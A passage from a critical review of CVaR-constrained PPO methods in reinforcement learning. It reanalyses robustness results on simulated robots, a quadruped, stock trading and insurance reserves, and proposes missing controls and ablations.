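| Robot | CPPO | PPO | Gap | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors |
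|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 182.5 ± 46.0 | 122.0 ± 7.9 | 60.5 | 14.8 | 4.1 |
| Hopper | 3144.6 ± 158.4 | 2726.0 ± 886.0 | 418.6 | 284.6 | 1.5 |
| Ant | 3514.7 ± 247.2 | 3372.2 ± 301.4 | 142.5 | 123.3 | 1.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 3680.5 ± 1121.3 | 3245.4 ± 947.3 | 435.1 | 464.2 | 0.9 |
| Walker2d | 3194.0 ± 648.2 | 2946.3 ± 944.3 | 247.7 | 362.2 | 0.7 |

The standard error is the typical random error in a gap between two averages of ten runs. Apart from Swimmer's gap, only Hopper's and Ant's exceed one standard error, and gaps of that size easily arise by chance. But if the two methods were equally good, the chance of all five gaps favouring CPPO would be only 1 in 32, so a modest overall advantage is plausible.

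The caption of the original table attributes these numbers to the "best policy", but the text describes them as averages over the ten final policies. If Ying and colleagues picked the best policy from each run, the returns are too high for every method, especially for methods whose performance fluctuates during training.

They tested robustness by changing the mass of every robot except Ant. In separate tests, they added Gaussian or adversarial noise to the observations. The adversarial noise uses the policy's gradient to make a small error as harmful as possible. They plot the average returns but give no numbers. By their account, CPPO did best under changed mass, "especially in Swimmer and Hopper". They also report clear gains on those two robots under Gaussian noise, and on those two and HalfCheetah under adversarial noise.

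These are also the robots on which CPPO had the largest percentage lead before any change. It was 50% ahead of PPO on Swimmer, 15% on Hopper and 13% on HalfCheetah, but only 8% on Walker2d. Its higher returns under disturbance may therefore come from the lead it already had.

### A higher return or a smaller drop

Suppose a change in mass lowers the returns of CPPO and PPO on Hopper by 500 points each. CPPO would fall from about 3,145 to 2,645 and PPO from 2,726 to 2,226. CPPO would still have the higher return, even though both lost the same amount. Its percentage loss would also be smaller, at 16% compared with 18% for PPO, but only because it started higher.

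*Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) measures robustness by how far a method's return falls from its level in the unchanged environment. After a mild change to a simulated robot's body, the paper's own method lost 42.1% of its return, while two other methods lost 62.4% and 78.9%.

The drop in return can also mislead, because a policy with a low return can't lose much. VPG and PG-CMDP, the two low-scoring baselines that Ying and colleagues found robust, had returns of only 888 and 1,039 on Hopper before the environment was changed. When choosing a policy for a changed environment, the return there is what matters. But the claim that a CVaR constraint makes policies robust is about how much the change reduces the return, so it needs evidence that constrained policies lose less than unconstrained policies that were equally good before the change.

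### The missing controls

Four comparisons would make the experiment much more informative:

- PPO with domain randomisation, which varies physical properties such as mass and friction during training. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) describes the basic version as maximising the average performance over a distribution of such properties.
- A method trained for robustness, for example against an adversary that pushes the robot. The same paper reports that training of this kind also helps with changes in friction and mass.
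- PPO policies with the same return as CPPO before the change, so that neither has a head start.
- CPPO with its penalty but a fixed threshold, to test whether learning the threshold contributes anything.

In *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025) compare their method, AD-RRL, with CPPO, PPO, PPO with domain randomisation, and M2TD3, which trains for the worst dynamics in a given set. They vary mass, friction and gravity on Hopper and HalfCheetah, and some of these properties or the motors' strength on three other tasks.

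Before any change to the physics, CPPO scored below PPO on four of the five tasks in this study, for example 2,596 against 2,999 on Hopper. None of the differences exceeds 1.4 standard errors, so the two methods performed about equally. Under changed physics, Foffano and colleagues found PPO and TRPO "surprisingly stable", which they attribute to a well-tuned implementation. They don't mention similar stability for CPPO. They had more reason to tune AD-RRL than either CPPO or PPO, so that incentive alone doesn't explain why CPPO did no better than PPO. CPPO's lead in the original experiment may therefore depend on the code or the settings.

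A sweep over several properties also shows where a method stops working. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) varies mass, inertia, friction and motor torque one at a time, from 0.5 to 1.5 times their normal values. It reports separate results for values inside and outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2, with five training runs and confidence intervals. Ying and colleagues changed only one physical property, mass, and did not separate their results this way.

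### A four-legged robot in eight changed environments

In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Zeng and Dixit supply one of the missing controls. All their policies, including PPO, trained with random joint settings and noisy observations. They trained CVaR policies with tail fractions of 0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, ten times each, and tested them in 1,000 parallel simulations per policy:

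| Change in the simulation | Best policies |
|---|---|
| Drifting noise in the measured velocity | Smaller tail fractions; 0.05 nearly doubles PPO's mean and CVaR |
| Commands to the joints delayed by 0.05 seconds | Smaller tail fractions; 0.05 nearly doubles PPO's mean and CVaR |
| Rough ground with height differences up to 10 cm | Smaller tail fractions |
| A random push every 5 seconds | Smaller tail fractions |
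| Random friction | 0.25 |
| Outdated observations with probability 0.6 | 0.25 |
| Joint gain between 10 and 50 | PPO |
| A slope of 20 degrees | PPO |

The paper's abstract claims nearly twice the mean and tail performance "in unseen environments", but the detailed results support this for only two of the eight environments.

A CVaR policy came first in six of the eight environments. This count is weak evidence for the CVaR constraint, because five of the six kinds of policy used one. If all six kinds were equally good, a CVaR policy would come first in 6.7 environments on average. The size of the gain under velocity noise and delay is stronger evidence, as is the steady improvement in performance with smaller tail fractions in four environments.

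PPO did best under changed joint gain and on the slope, which Zeng and Dixit consider the two conditions closest to training. Their view is hard to accept, because most of the test range for joint gain lies outside the training range and the training ground was flat. A more cautious reading is that a smaller tail fraction helps with some changes and hurts with others, and we can't yet predict which.

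The simulation resets the robots every 100 time steps, which is two seconds at the real robot's pace, so the test can miss failures that develop slowly. The only method without a CVaR constraint was PPO, trained with fairly narrow randomisation that didn't include pushes, delays or rough ground. PPO might have caught up if its training had included them. Zeng and Dixit trained the original CPPO to compare learning curves but didn't test it under these disturbances.

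### The same policies on a real robot

Zeng and Dixit then ran three of the policies on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, on flat ground, on a ramp and on artificial grass with soft cones hidden underneath:

| Policy | Reward per second, flat | Reward per second, ramp | Reward per second, grass | Success, ramp | Success, grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tail fraction 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 1.01 | 55% | 85% |
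| Tail fraction 0.25 | 1.31 | 1.32 | 1.14 | 70% | 60% |
| PPO | 1.35 | 1.18 | 1.09 | 30% | 55% |

On the ramp, the policy with a tail fraction of 0.05 had a lower return than PPO, but its return dropped less from flat ground (0.10 against 0.17). The policy with a tail fraction of 0.25 did better than PPO on both measures. These differences are uncertain because the reward varied a lot between trials. On grass, for example, PPO lost 0.26 and the 0.05 policy lost 0.04, a difference of only about 1.5 standard errors with 15 trials.

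Zeng and Dixit state that they ran 15 trials per policy and terrain, but the success rates don't fit that number. Of the six percentages, only 60% is an exact share of 15. Rounding to the nearest 5% would explain 55% and 85%, but not 70% or 30%, which would require 10.5 and 4.5 successes. All six percentages are possible with 20 trials.

With 20 trials, the ramp result would be 14 successes for the 0.25 policy and 6 for PPO. If the two were equally reliable, a difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. For the best result on grass, 17 successes against 11, the chance would be about 8%. Both calculations compare PPO with whichever CVaR policy did better on that terrain, which makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is. Repeated trials also don't show how much the result would vary between training runs.

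The cautious 0.05 policy took shorter steps and failed to climb the ramp in 30% of trials. At a commanded speed of 1 metre per second, it stopped advancing both on the ramp and when a foot got caught in a cone. PPO moved faster but lost its balance more often. The 0.05 policy may be more stable partly because it walks more slowly. Running a PPO policy with a lower speed command could test this.

Zeng and Dixit also let the robot choose its policy with a bandit algorithm, which tries each policy and increasingly uses the one with the highest observed reward. On grass, the algorithm stopped using the 0.05 policy, the safest one, although it had by far the highest success rate. The algorithm maximises the training reward, and this policy received less of it. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge this limitation.

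### Trading on past prices

*FinRL-DeepSeek* (Benhenda, 2025) applies CPPO to trading Nasdaq-100 stocks. The constraint applies to the return of a whole training episode. In some versions, a language model scores financial news for risk, and these scores raise or lower the return by up to 10%. The agents trained on data from 2013 to 2018 and traded on data from 2019 to 2023.

Without news, the CVaR constraint didn't reduce tail losses. After two million training steps, CVaR, apparently the average of the worst daily returns, was −0.0439 for CPPO and −0.0394 for PPO. CPPO also had a lower information ratio (−0.0148 against 0.0100), which compares the return above a benchmark with its variability. Benhenda considered PPO too volatile after 400,000 steps but gave no risk figures for that test.

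The study has only two long runs, and its results suggest that chance could explain the 0.0045 gap in CVaR between PPO and CPPO. PPO's CVaR was −0.0375 when news could change its trades by up to 0.1%, and −0.0459 when the limit was 1%. These two versions of PPO are similar, yet their CVaRs differ by 0.0084, nearly twice the gap between PPO and CPPO. In these runs, PPO and the version of CPPO with news both beat the index. PPO appeared stronger in rising markets and CPPO with news in falling ones, but the news signal also changed CPPO's trades, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint.

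The constraint also probably did not measure market risk. If every training episode replays the same six years of prices, as is usual in such simulations, episodes differ only through the agent's random choices. The worst episodes are then the ones with unlucky trades rather than a market crash. At 20,000 steps per update and about 1,500 trading days per episode, a batch would hold about 13 episodes, so a 5% tail would contain less than one episode.

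The formula is also a problem, because Benhenda gives α = 0.05 as an example for the worst 5% of episodes but divides the hinge penalty by 1 − α. With α = 0.05, the formula averages over the worst 95% of episodes, so the result is close to the plain mean.

### Insurance reserves under stress

Dong's study of insurance reserves includes the CVaR of the shortfalls in the PPO agent's reward as a penalty with a fixed weight of 8. The method uses no learned threshold and no multiplier, and it sets no limit on the CVaR.

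In simulations based on workers' compensation claims, the agent's shortfalls had a CVaR of 0.98 at α = 0.95, and reserves fell below the required minimum 1% of the time. The best traditional method had a CVaR of 1.15 and a violation rate of 5%. For other liability claims, the agent had a CVaR of 0.91 and a violation rate of 2%, compared with 1.26 and 9% for the best traditional method. Dong averages over several training runs but doesn't say how many.

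In the stress tests, Dong holds an economic shock at a constant level for a whole episode. As the shock rises from 0.8 to 2.0, the CVaR for workers' compensation rises from 0.90 to 1.02 and the violation rate from 1% to 4%. Performance worsens gradually, but even the largest shock is within the range the agent trained on, since shocks in the recession phase of training have a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. In a harder test, Dong puts an agent trained only in calm and moderate conditions into a recession, and reports that its risk stayed "bounded" but gives no figures.

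The study doesn't test a PPO agent without the CVaR penalty, so we can't tell whether the penalty helped. The agent observes economic shocks directly, whereas the traditional methods don't react to them. The agent's reward also contains a penalty of 5 for each unit of shortfall and 10 for each violation.

The CVaR penalty may have contributed little. It depends on a buffer of the last 1,024 shortfalls, of which about 51 are in the tail at α = 0.95. Raising one tail shortfall by a unit therefore raises the estimated CVaR by about 1/51 and the penalty by 8/51, or 0.16, at each step while that shortfall remains in the tail. The direct penalty rises by 5 at once, and the episode would have to last about 32 steps for the CVaR penalty to add up to the same amount.

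In a sensitivity test, by contrast, raising α from 0.90 to 0.95 lowers the CVaR from 1.02 to 0.94 and the violation rate from 3% to 1%. However, Dong labels these values "illustrative" in one place and describes them as results of full evaluation runs in another.

### Separating the penalty from the threshold

Zeng and Dixit's simulations are the best evidence that extra weight on bad episodes can make a policy more robust, because the CVaR policies and PPO had the same randomised training and ten runs each. But their moving floor probably drove the multiplier to its cap, in which case the experiment tested a fixed tail penalty rather than a constraint.

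Foffano and colleagues provide further evidence that emphasizing bad episodes can help, even in an algorithm that never estimates the VaR. Their method, AD-RRL, builds on PolyGRAD, which trains a policy on episodes that a diffusion model generates. AD-RRL steers that model towards episodes with low returns. PolyGRAD scored slightly higher on the unchanged Hopper, 3,347 against 3,280, but AD-RRL was more robust when the physics changed.

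None of these experiments shows that a learned threshold helps. In CPPO and in Zeng and Dixit's method, the penalty and the learned threshold always occur together, and neither paper reports the threshold's values. A direct test would train three versions with the same fixed multiplier, so that a poor threshold couldn't also change the penalty's weight:

| Return threshold | What the penalty does |
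|---|---|
| Learned, as in CPPO | Penalises bad episodes if the threshold follows the quantile |
| Quantile of recent returns, recomputed for each batch | Penalises bad episodes without a learned threshold |
| A constant above every return | Penalises every episode in proportion to its shortfall, so it only rewards a higher mean |

If the version with the constant were as robust as CPPO, the focus on bad episodes would not explain CPPO's results. The benefit could then come from the stronger push towards high returns, which PPO might match with a higher learning rate. If the recomputed quantile did as well as the learned threshold and both beat the constant, the benefit would come from the tail penalty rather than from learning its threshold.
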